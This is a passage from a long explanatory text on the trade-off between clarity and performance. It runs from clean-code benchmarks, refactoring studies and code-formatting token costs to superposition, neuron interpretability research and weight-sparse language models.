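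Sorting and separate arrays work here because numbers can be added in any order, but many programs have to process their data in a particular order. *When Dispatch Mechanism Choice Stops Mattering* gives the example of an audio program that sends each sample through different effects depending on its frequency band, so it can't simply process everything of one type first.

### Slow rules and clear code

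Arthur O'Dwyer (2023), replying to Muratori on a mailing list for C++ standards, described abstraction (a clear overall structure), understandability (clear details) and performance as three corners of a triangle, of which a programmer can have any two. On this view, clean code gives up performance to get the other two. Muratori's code gives up abstraction to gain speed, and O'Dwyer thinks its details become only a little harder to follow.

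Muratori's table version, which ran at least ten times as fast as the class hierarchy, is also much shorter, with one small table and one line of arithmetic in place of five classes. The test therefore measures how much certain rules slow code down, and is weak evidence about how much clarity itself does. If the table version is also easier to read, the class hierarchy isn't on the frontier at all, at least for this task. O'Dwyer allows for such cases, saying that code can get worse on all three counts if a programmer uses a technique without needing its benefits.

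But here too, shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand. In the table version, a circle's "height" is really its radius, and a newcomer has to work out why. The formula also doesn't work for an irregular pentagon. Muratori measured only speed, so nobody knows which version readers would understand faster or repair more reliably. The rules are also mostly meant for large programs, where the alternative to small functions may be one function thousands of lines long, so an example that fits on a page can't show much of their benefit.

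### How often the code runs

A slow loop may not matter if the program rarely runs it. *Once more about clean code* (2023) describes a backend service that its author wrote as a beginner in 2013. The code was horrible, but hardly anyone used the service, so it made no difference.

A short formula shows how much this objection is worth. Suppose that the fast version of a program takes one unit of time and that some loop accounts for a share *f* of it. A clearer version of the loop takes *s* times as long, and the rest of the program stays the same. Then

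total time = 1 − *f* + *f* · *s*

With *s* = 10 and *f* = 3%, the total is 0.97 + 0.30 = 1.27, so the program takes 27% longer. If the loop is half the program, the total is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. The table gives the result for three of the slowdowns that Muratori measured:

| Loop's share of the fast program | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1.02 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
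| 50% | 1.25 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

A loop's share of the running time depends heavily on which program is measured. If a loop takes 3% of the fast program's time and ten times as long in the slow program, it accounts for 0.30/1.27, or about 24%, of the slow program's time. A developer who starts with the slow program and measures where the time goes will therefore notice the loop. If the loop takes only 3% of the slow program's time, making it ten times faster saves 2.7%, and the developer may reasonably leave it alone.

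Programmers often defend slow code by quoting Donald Knuth's December 1974 article "Structured Programming with go to Statements": "premature optimization is the root of all evil". Skarupke (2025), in *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper*, complains that people always misuse the line. Knuth was writing about small efficiencies in noncritical parts of a program, which he says programmers should forget about 97% of the time. He immediately warns them not to pass up opportunities in the "critical 3%", as quoted in Softpanorama's *Premature Optimization is the root of all evil*. He says a good programmer will look carefully at the critical code, but only after identifying it.

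Knuth's 3% refers to how often efficiency is worth worrying about, while *f* in the formula is a share of running time. A small piece of critical code can easily take half of that time. A factor of ten is also larger than the small efficiencies Knuth said to ignore.

In his article, Knuth recommends starting with a readable and correct program, even if it is slow, and then speeding it up where necessary, which may make those parts less readable. Only a few places then become harder to understand. The method works if those places are easy to find and can be changed separately.

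Muratori doubts that they can. If a program's formulas are spread over many classes, he argues, nobody is likely to notice that they share a pattern, and extracting it later may take an extensive rewrite. He also thinks the slowdown affects the whole program. If everything runs ten times slower than it could, *f* is 1, the program takes ten times as long, and measuring it won't reveal any one loop that needs fixing.

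So a lot depends on whether the running time of real programs is concentrated in a few parts of the code or spread throughout it. The shapes test can't settle this, because its loop is the whole program. Muratori's worry about late changes seems justified for programs like games, where speed is known to matter from the start, because the choice between pointers and flat records affects all the code that uses the data. His worry hardly applies to the little-used backend service.

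### From Python to tuned code

Matrix multiplication shows a much wider range of speeds. It is the main example in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that, now that hardware is improving more slowly, software, algorithms and hardware architecture are the most promising places to look for more performance. According to David Mytton's *Paper notes* on the article, rewriting the four-line calculation from Python in C made it 47 times as fast, and further tuning made it 62,806 times as fast as the Python version.

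Those two numbers might suggest that readable code is tens of thousands of times slower than it needs to be. Teaching slides from FastCode, which list the steps for a separate run of the same kind of example, show why that would be misleading:

| Version | Seconds | Speed relative to Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C with the loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
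| … and compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 385 |
| … and parallel loops | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| … and compiler vectorization | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| … and AVX instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |
| Intel's professional library | 0.41 | 51,497 |

The order of the loops alone made the C program 6.5 times as fast. To multiply matrices *A* and *B*, a program computes each entry of the result as

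*C*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *A*ᵢₖ *B*ₖⱼ

using three nested loops, over *i*, *j* and *k*. They can run in any order. But C stores a matrix row by row, so if the innermost loop runs over *k*, it goes down a column of *B* and lands in a different part of memory at each step. If the innermost loop runs over *j*, it moves along a row, and each block of memory brings in several numbers that the program is about to use. This is the same problem as with the scattered shapes, and the solution doesn't add a single line. At most, the code needs a comment to say why the loops are in that order.

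Switching on the compiler's optimizations gave another factor of 3.25 with no change to the source code. Parallel loops, which share the work among the processor's cores, gave a further factor of 18. The program was then 6,921 times as fast as the Python version, and it was still three nested loops. The remaining steps added a factor of 7.7. They include the ones that make code hard to read, such as splitting the matrices recursively into blocks and naming individual processor instructions.

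Most of the speedup in this example therefore comes from changes that barely make the code harder to read for someone who knows C. The last few changes make it much harder. In *Introduction and Matrix Multiplication*, the first lecture of an MIT course on performance, Leiserson likewise tells students that making code fast tends to make it unreadable, and that the art is in making it both fast and readable.

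Intel's library almost matches the hand-tuned version, and its users don't have to read its code. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found the same with NumPy, a library for numerical work in Python. Plain Python took 513 seconds, a simple C program took 2.2 and NumPy took 0.17. A NumPy user writes one short line of Python and gets about 3,000 times the speed of the plain version. In Flint's terms, the library is a good abstraction layer, because "this multiplies two matrices" is a simple and accurate story. A small group of specialists still has to write, check and repair the code inside.

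This approach works unusually well for matrix multiplication, which is so common that experts have spent years making it fast. Most programs contain loops for which no such library exists. The speed ratios vary a lot between set-ups. C was 18 times as fast as Python in the FastCode slides, 47 times in the figures from *Science* and 233 times in PyPy's test. Differences in compiler settings could explain much of this variation. PyPy warns that Python is completely unsuited to this problem, so the figures exaggerate how slow Python is in general.

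### Tidying up real programs

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to understand and maintain. It is a more typical test of how clearer code affects speed than four shapes or one famous calculation. *How Software Refactoring Impacts Execution Time* (Traini, Di Pompeo and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of Java projects that come with their own speed tests. The researchers searched the projects' histories for changes that only refactored the code under test, then ran the tests before and after each change. Their main analysis covers 150 refactorings in 17 projects.

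In more than 75% of the comparisons, speed didn't measurably change. Slowdowns and speedups each made up around 10%. Half of the slowdowns were between 2% and 6%, and changes of more than 15% in either direction were rare.

Refactorings that break code into smaller parts were the riskiest, which partly supports Muratori's complaint about small functions. Splitting a class in two slowed down 16% of the tests it affected, and moving part of a function into a new function slowed down 12%. One likely reason is that more classes can mean more objects, and Java programs sometimes pause to clear away objects they no longer need.

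Smaller functions can also make a Java program faster. Java compiles code while the program runs, and it can speed up a call by copying the function into the place that calls it. By default, it only does this if the function is at most 35 bytes long, or at most 325 bytes and called very often. Developers of the logging tool Log4j split up a large function so that Java could do this. Traini and colleagues measured only slowdowns from that change, though the speedup may take thousands of calls to appear.

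These results probably understate how much careless refactoring would slow code, because developers had already filtered the changes for speed. In most of the projects, they refactored speed-critical functions less often than other functions. In the networking project Netty, a change that slowed two speed tests by up to 5% was held up until its author fixed it. Even then, Traini and colleagues found slowdowns of up to three times in other tests that the developers hadn't looked at.

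In *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*, Wang, Li and Tan (2026) avoided this filter by running a controlled experiment alongside a study of real changes. They mainly measured energy rather than time, but the two moved together in the controlled experiment. For that experiment, they wrote Java examples of 68 types of refactoring and ran most of them on inputs of five sizes. Energy use changed significantly in 51.8% of the comparisons, and by at least 10% in 27.9%. Of 481 real changes from 430 projects, only 7.5% had a significant effect, although two-thirds of those effects were at least 10%.

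One of their examples replaces a loop that collects the names of all programmers in a list with a pipeline that filters the people by job, takes their names and collects the results. Many Java programmers find the pipeline easier to read. It used more energy at every size, from 12% more for 1,000 people to 27% more for 100,000, but the increase fell to 15% for a million. Of all the refactorings they could compare in this way, 45.3% had a different kind of effect at different sizes, such as an increase at one size and no change at another, so a developer who tests a tidier version on a single input can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

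Breaking a few rules gave Muratori a factor of ten in speed, while real refactorings mostly change speed by a few percent. The formula above explains much of the difference. If a change makes a piece of code ten times slower and that piece takes 0.56% of the running time, the new running time is 0.9944 + 0.056 = 1.05 times the old, a slowdown of 5%. Java compiles code while the program runs, which may also help because the compiler can use information about which functions the program actually calls. A single refactoring is also a much smaller change than redesigning all of a program's data.

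Neither refactoring study tested whether people understood the new code better. They show how much speed code loses when developers make the changes they usually make for clarity, which isn't quite the same as how much speed it loses for a given gain in understanding.

### What formatting costs a language model

Compilers for most languages ignore indentation and blank lines, so programmers could once use as much of them as they liked. But language models now read and write a great deal of code, and they process it in short pieces of text called tokens. Every token, including those used for layout, takes computing time, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

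In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how code layout affects ten models in four programming languages. The models had to fill in a missing section in the middle of a program. The researchers gave them either normally formatted code or code without the indentation, line breaks and spaces that the language didn't require, and left names and comments unchanged.

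Removing the formatting cut the number of input tokens by 24.5% on average, and the models did about as well as before. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1% of the problems with formatting and 80.0% without. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4o at the time, $2.50 per million input tokens, this saves about 61 cents per million tokens of code. The saving would be smaller on everyday code. In large samples of real files, layout made up 14.7% of the tokens in Java and about 13% in C++ and C#, but only 4.0% in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar.

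The models kept writing neatly formatted code even when their input had no formatting. Clear instructions to omit it reduced GPT-4o's output by 27.2% in Java, C++ and C# without making it less accurate. The same approach failed with Gemini 1.5, which often deleted spaces that the language needed, so its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. After fine-tuning, or further training, on just 50 examples of unformatted Java, Gemini's output in that language shrank by 35.9% with no significant loss of accuracy. These models are old now, but newer ones still use computation for each formatting token.

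Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes formatting from code before a model reads it and restores the formatting before a person does, in 76 milliseconds on average. Both versions describe the same program, so a team can keep the readable one and send the model the shorter one.

The trick works because layout follows from the code's grammar, so a tool can always restore it, which isn't true of names and comments. If a model shortened every name to one letter to save tokens, no formatting tool could recover the originals, and Hofmeister and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers would be slower as a result. The same risk arises when an AI system rewrites code for speed and is scored only on running time. That score doesn't reward descriptive names or a structure that people can follow, so reviewers would need to ask for those separately.

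## Why trained networks mix concepts in their neurons

A programmer who needs another variable can create and name one, but a neural network has a fixed number of neurons, and training may have to fit far more concepts into the network than it has neurons. When researchers examined individual neurons, they found many that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make a network hard to understand because a reader can't tell from a neuron's activity alone which of its meanings applies.

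The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. If that is right, the mixing helps the network perform, and restricting each neuron to one concept will make it less capable.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The outputs of two neurons are two numbers, which together describe an arrow on a sheet of paper. A network can store a concept as a direction, so that the arrow points that way when the concept is present. Two concepts fit at right angles, one per neuron, but a third has to overlap with them or be left out.

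In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out when overlapping is worthwhile. A simplified version of their set-up has three concepts, each present with probability *p* regardless of the others. The network adds up the arrows of the concepts that are present, then uses the sum to estimate whether each concept is present (1) or absent (0). Its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true value, added up over the three concepts.

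If the network drops the third concept and always reports it as absent, it makes an error of 1 whenever that concept occurs, so the average error is *p*.

The alternative is to keep all three as arrows of length 1, with 120 degrees between them. To recover a concept, the network measures how far the summed arrow reaches in that concept's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. An arrow reaches −½ along a direction 120 degrees away, which gives these results:

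- If one concept is present, it reads 1. The other two read −½, which becomes 0, so there is no error.
- If two are present, each reads 1 − ½ = ½, and the absent one reads −1, which becomes 0. The error is ¼ + ¼ = ½.
- If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and everything reads 0, for an error of 3.

Exactly two concepts are present with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three with probability *p*³. The average error is therefore

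½ · 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3 · *p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

| How often each concept occurs (*p*) | Error from dropping the third | Error from overlapping all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000015 |

The gain from keeping a concept is proportional to *p*, the probability that it occurs. Interference occurs only when two concepts appear at once, so for small *p* it grows with *p*². Making every concept ten times rarer cuts the gain by a factor of ten and the interference by about a hundred. When *p* is below about 0.46, overlapping gives a lower error than dropping the third concept and always guessing 0 for it. A network that drops the concept can do slightly better by always guessing *p*, which reduces its error to *p* − *p*² and the break-even point to exactly ⅓. Most things a language model could usefully know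 about, such as a particular town or error message, occur far less often than either threshold.

Replacing negative readings with zero is essential. Otherwise, a single concept would produce two false readings of −½ every time it occurred, and the average error for rare concepts would be about 1.5*p*, which is worse than dropping one concept. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

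The same example shows why the neurons seem to mix concepts. If the first concept points along (1, 0), the other two point along (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, and the second responds to two of them in opposite ways. Each concept still has a definite direction, but someone who examines one neuron at a time won't see it.

Small trained networks develop such arrangements. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five equally important concepts, each present 5% of the time, it arranged them as a regular pentagon. With common concepts of unequal importance, a similar network represented only the two most important. Larger spaces offer much more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers chose the concepts themselves, though, and said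 it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

### Why tidy neurons should cost performance

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and the data contain 5,000 useful concepts, nearly all of them rare. If each neuron represents only one concept, the network can't represent the other 4,000. It can represent many of them if concepts share neurons, though the concepts will then interfere with each other a little. So if the same holds for real networks, requiring one concept per neuron should make a network of a fixed size worse.

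Adding neurons would make room for more concepts, but concepts might still share neurons. There is no obvious limit to how finely a network can divide up the world, and each finer distinction may lower the loss slightly. A network with 5,000 neurons could give each of the original concepts its own neuron, but it might do better by having 50,000 finer concepts share those neurons.

The argument rests on the assumptions that having one concept per neuron is what makes a network readable and that training uses the available room well. The toy score also requires the network to recover every concept separately, which matters for some of the later evidence.

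### Softmax linear units

Three months before the toy models, largely the same group at Anthropic had tried to discourage the mixing in real language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the formula that turns the sum a neuron receives into its output. In most language models of the time, a neuron's output depended only on its own sum. In the new version, the neurons of a layer compete. If neuron *i* receives *x*ᵢ, its output is

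SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out nearly unchanged. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) come out as ¼ each. A concept that has a neuron to itself therefore passes through almost intact, while a concept spread over several neurons loses most of its strength.

The new function made neurons much easier to read but the models much worse. A model using it performed like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. This comes close to directly measuring how much performance a model of fixed size loses when its neurons are made easier to read. However, the function may also have hurt training in ways unrelated to superposition, and it discouraged concepts from overlapping without preventing it.

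The researchers then added a LayerNorm after the new function, a standard step that rescales all of a layer's outputs together so that their overall size stays the same. The loss in performance disappeared. At sizes up to about 50 billion weights, models with the new function and LayerNorm did as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To test readability, the researchers looked at 60 neurons from the new model and 60 from the ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which was which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons were interpretable, compared with about 60% of the new models'. At the largest size, 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a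 difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

So the change seemed to make neurons more readable for free, at least in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it wasn't free. The denominator in the formula is the same for every neuron in a layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · e^*x*)

If a concept was spread thinly across neurons and the new function shrank it, LayerNorm could enlarge it again before it reached the next layer. The evaluators had looked at the neurons before that step. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". When one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples, unrelated text was much more common among the weak responses after LayerNorm than before it. His check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the result is what one would expect if the network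 were still overlapping concepts where the evaluators had not looked.

They called the method "a double-edged sword" because it made some concepts easier to find but may have made others harder to find. Someone who looked only at the easier ones could wrongly believe they had seen everything. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their readability test too, because it covers only strong responses, and a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly but several when it responds weakly.

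The episode also counted as evidence for superposition, because performance returned just when the network regained a way to overlap concepts. Elhage and colleagues called this evidence circumstantial. For several years, many researchers nevertheless treated neurons as the wrong thing to study and turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list.

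### Neurons with one main job

In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and found that they mixed concepts much less than expected. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

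In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some must come from the standard. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately means a neuron that does an unrelated job in each direction counts as clean twice. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the share depends on how weak a response one includes and what counts as a single thing.

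He attributes many of the apparent mixtures to neurons branching out from what they first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without that history, the phrase looks unrelated to the letters.

His result for images bears more directly on the conflict. InceptionV1 is the older image network that supplied much of the early evidence, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with later architectural improvements that people had introduced to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated things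 the way superposition would predict.

Cammarata's colleagues tested a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, but they accept that some really are polysemantic.

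A neuron can also seem to mix concepts because people study what activates it and ignore its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

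That figure isn't the share of neurons that contribute several concepts, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts but never two at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to carry out a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a test of grammar, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by importance, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activity. If *m* is the strength of the preference for the right verb, the circuit's score is

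faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with every neuron averaged) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with every neuron averaged)

A circuit that reproduces the full preference scores 1. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored very close to 1, and averaging only those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the researchers counted each one separately at every position in the text. Circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

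Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse, partly because researchers took their measurements after the layer had mixed its neurons' outputs. Measuring before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of ranking neurons closed the rest of the gap.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Adjusting the group for the general idea of a state had no such effect on the model's top answer.

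### If most neurons are already tidy

If ordinary training already gives most neurons one main job, requiring this should reduce capability only slightly, because it excludes few of the networks that training would produce anyway. The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that changes made to improve learning can also improve readability. Arora and colleagues see a similar trend in language models, where newer designs such as mixtures of experts use fewer neurons at a time.

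This suggests that real networks may not meet the conditions that the arithmetic of superposition assumes, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic itself. In the toy score, giving two concepts the same direction is a poor choice. Each reads ½ when either is present, so the average error is about *p*, no better than dropping one of them. But a language model only has to predict text, not recover every concept separately, and two kinds of car usually lead to much the same prediction. Merging them may then make its predictions only slightly worse, and a network short of neurons may do better with broad categories than with unrelated mixtures. Cammarata's smaller networks fit this explanation, though nobody has shown that it is correct.

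Overlap may also occur outside the neurons. A transformer's layers pass information to each other by adding to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers and all 459,000 neurons add to it, so their contributions have to overlap even if each neuron represents only one concept.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how this can affect the connections in a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 256 numbers. After the letters "IN", the strongest direct connection raises the probability of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection only does harm, and it exists because the network passes so many connections through so few numbers. The researchers wrote out every connection separately, which turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. They could remove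 the least effective 70% with hardly any increase in loss, but the remaining useful connections still outnumbered the original weights. So even when each unit is easy to interpret, the connections between units can be very hard to understand.

The grammar circuit in Llama has a similar problem. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections instead, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the preference. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

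It isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to understand in this respect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to Cammarata by a group called inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three model families that don't use a mixture of experts. For someone trying to follow a computation, the number matters more than the share. The group hasn't yet tested the 90% estimate.

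The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed may also matter more than the 2.9% rise in loss makes it seem. If a model's loss is 2, in the units that Elhage and colleagues used, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. In the SoLU experiments, a loss difference of roughly 0.01 was equivalent to a difference of about 5% in model size. At that rate, removing the weak activations would be like making the model about a quarter smaller. This is a crude conversion between very different models, and training a model without weak activations from the start might raise its loss less. Even so, it is a reason not to dismiss weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, especially since the overlap between concepts in the SoLU models may have been hidden in them.

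Another gap is that a neuron description that works well on the ordinary text people study may not cover unexpected situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by a LessWrong user called testingthewaters, points out that people wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some evidence on practical use. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

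The language-model studies show that neurons are more readable than people had thought, but none of them compared a normally trained model with one of the same size held to one concept per neuron. They therefore don't measure how much performance a model would lose under that restriction. Researchers have come closer to measuring such a loss by restricting the connections between neurons, as in the weight-sparse models.

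## The cost of training a network with few connections

A neuron with one clear job may still have thousands of connections, so it can take part in more interactions than anyone can follow. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse models, which lack nearly all of these connections. Their comparison of models with different total sizes and numbers of connections is the most direct measurement so far of the frontier between capability and interpretability in language models.

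### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They were trained on Python code that two larger OpenAI models had written. Training begins with every weight in use. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, which effectively cuts those connections. The number it keeps shrinks steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left nonzero.

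A connection that has been cut can return later in training. Each training step calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, including weights that are currently zero. If the next update makes one of these larger than a weight that had been kept, the larger one is kept and the other is set to zero. Training must therefore determine which connections the network has as well as how strong they are.

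Concepts should be easier to find in a network with few connections. Spreading a concept over 20 neurons requires connections to all 20, so such a network does better if it keeps the concept in one or two neurons. This discourages superposition but doesn't rule it out.

The models also include a complete table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The table is full of nonzero numbers, but each has an obvious meaning, and the scarce connections don't have to store the same information.

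### Counting the connections in a circuit

In each of the team's 20 test tasks, a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the right choice depends on whether a variable started as a set or a string. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

These circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads or writes information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To remove a node, the researchers froze it at its average activity, so that it no longer carried information about the current text. They selected which nodes to keep through a separate round of training that penalized both mistakes on the task and the number of nodes. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about e^(−0.15), or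 86%. The researchers then counted the remaining edges.

They compared a sparse model with a dense one, meaning an ordinary model that uses nearly all its weights, that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The reverse test also worked, since freezing only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task. (Neither test proves that a circuit is fully faithful, as the researchers acknowledge.)

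Changing the models one way at a time gave these results:

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More zeros, same total size | Lower | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Higher | Smaller |
| More training text | Higher | Usually larger |

With present methods, the computer still does the arithmetic for weights that are zero, so training a model of a given total size takes about the same compute however many of its weights are zero. Setting more weights to zero therefore shows how much capability a model loses when it is made more readable, with compute held roughly fixed.

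Doubling the width of every layer gives each matrix about four times as many positions. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and training has more positions to choose from. This may be why a larger total size helps, though the larger model also takes more compute to train.

Training the models on more text, without changing the number of connections, made them better at predicting code and usually made their circuits larger. This suggests that the conflict may not go away as training improves.

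Making the models larger has also helped only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

### Closing a string

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so the researchers worked through three by hand. They picked circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

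The first circuit closes strings. A Python programmer can open a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark but has to close it with the same kind. The model does this as follows:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to an opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
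2. In a later layer, an attention head looks back from the end of the string. A head compares a "query" at the current token with a "key" at each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. Here the key comes from the detector and the value from the neuron that records the type. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type.
3. If the copied number is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark. If it is negative, the model uses a single one.

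The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, 32 of which are outside the circuit. To know everything these four parts do, a person would have to follow those 32 as well, which seems manageable.

The researchers also looked at one of the circuit's nodes across all kinds of Python code. Its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because its pattern was so clean, and they say other nodes are less so.

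### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines how many brackets close a list. A simple Python list ends with one closing bracket, while a list whose last item is another list ends with two. The circuit first detects opening brackets. One attention head then averages this signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to require two closing brackets.

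An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. In ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is 2/40 = 0.05, and the model will probably close it with one bracket instead of two. A stray opening bracket in a comment would raise the average of the ten-token simple list to 0.2 and probably cause the opposite mistake.

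Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the model made them. Dense models of similar capability, whose circuits nobody had worked out, also failed on long nested lists. As with the sorting networks, knowing how the model works suggested inputs that a tester might not have thought of, such as the stray bracket in a comment.

The account of this circuit is less complete than the one for strings. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers' description omits another 59 neurons and channels, with 1,217 more edges. They think it would be hard to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They could only outline how the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, works.

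### Why the models cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. If training the dense model costs $1 million, training an equally capable sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion. A sparse model trained for $1 million would be about as capable as a dense model trained for $1,000 to $10,000.

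Training a network with few connections is inefficient partly because of hardware. People train language models on GPUs, chips whose fastest circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A block can be as large as 128 by 256, or 32,768 positions. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 of those positions hold nonzero weights, but the chip multiplies all of them.

GPUs also have slower circuits that can skip the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, the fast circuits do about 989 trillion operations a second and the slower ones about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros can therefore save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, and in practice the researchers found that it did so below 1%. If 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero, the chip would do a thousandth of the work at about a sixteenth of the speed, so the calculation could be at most about 60 times faster.

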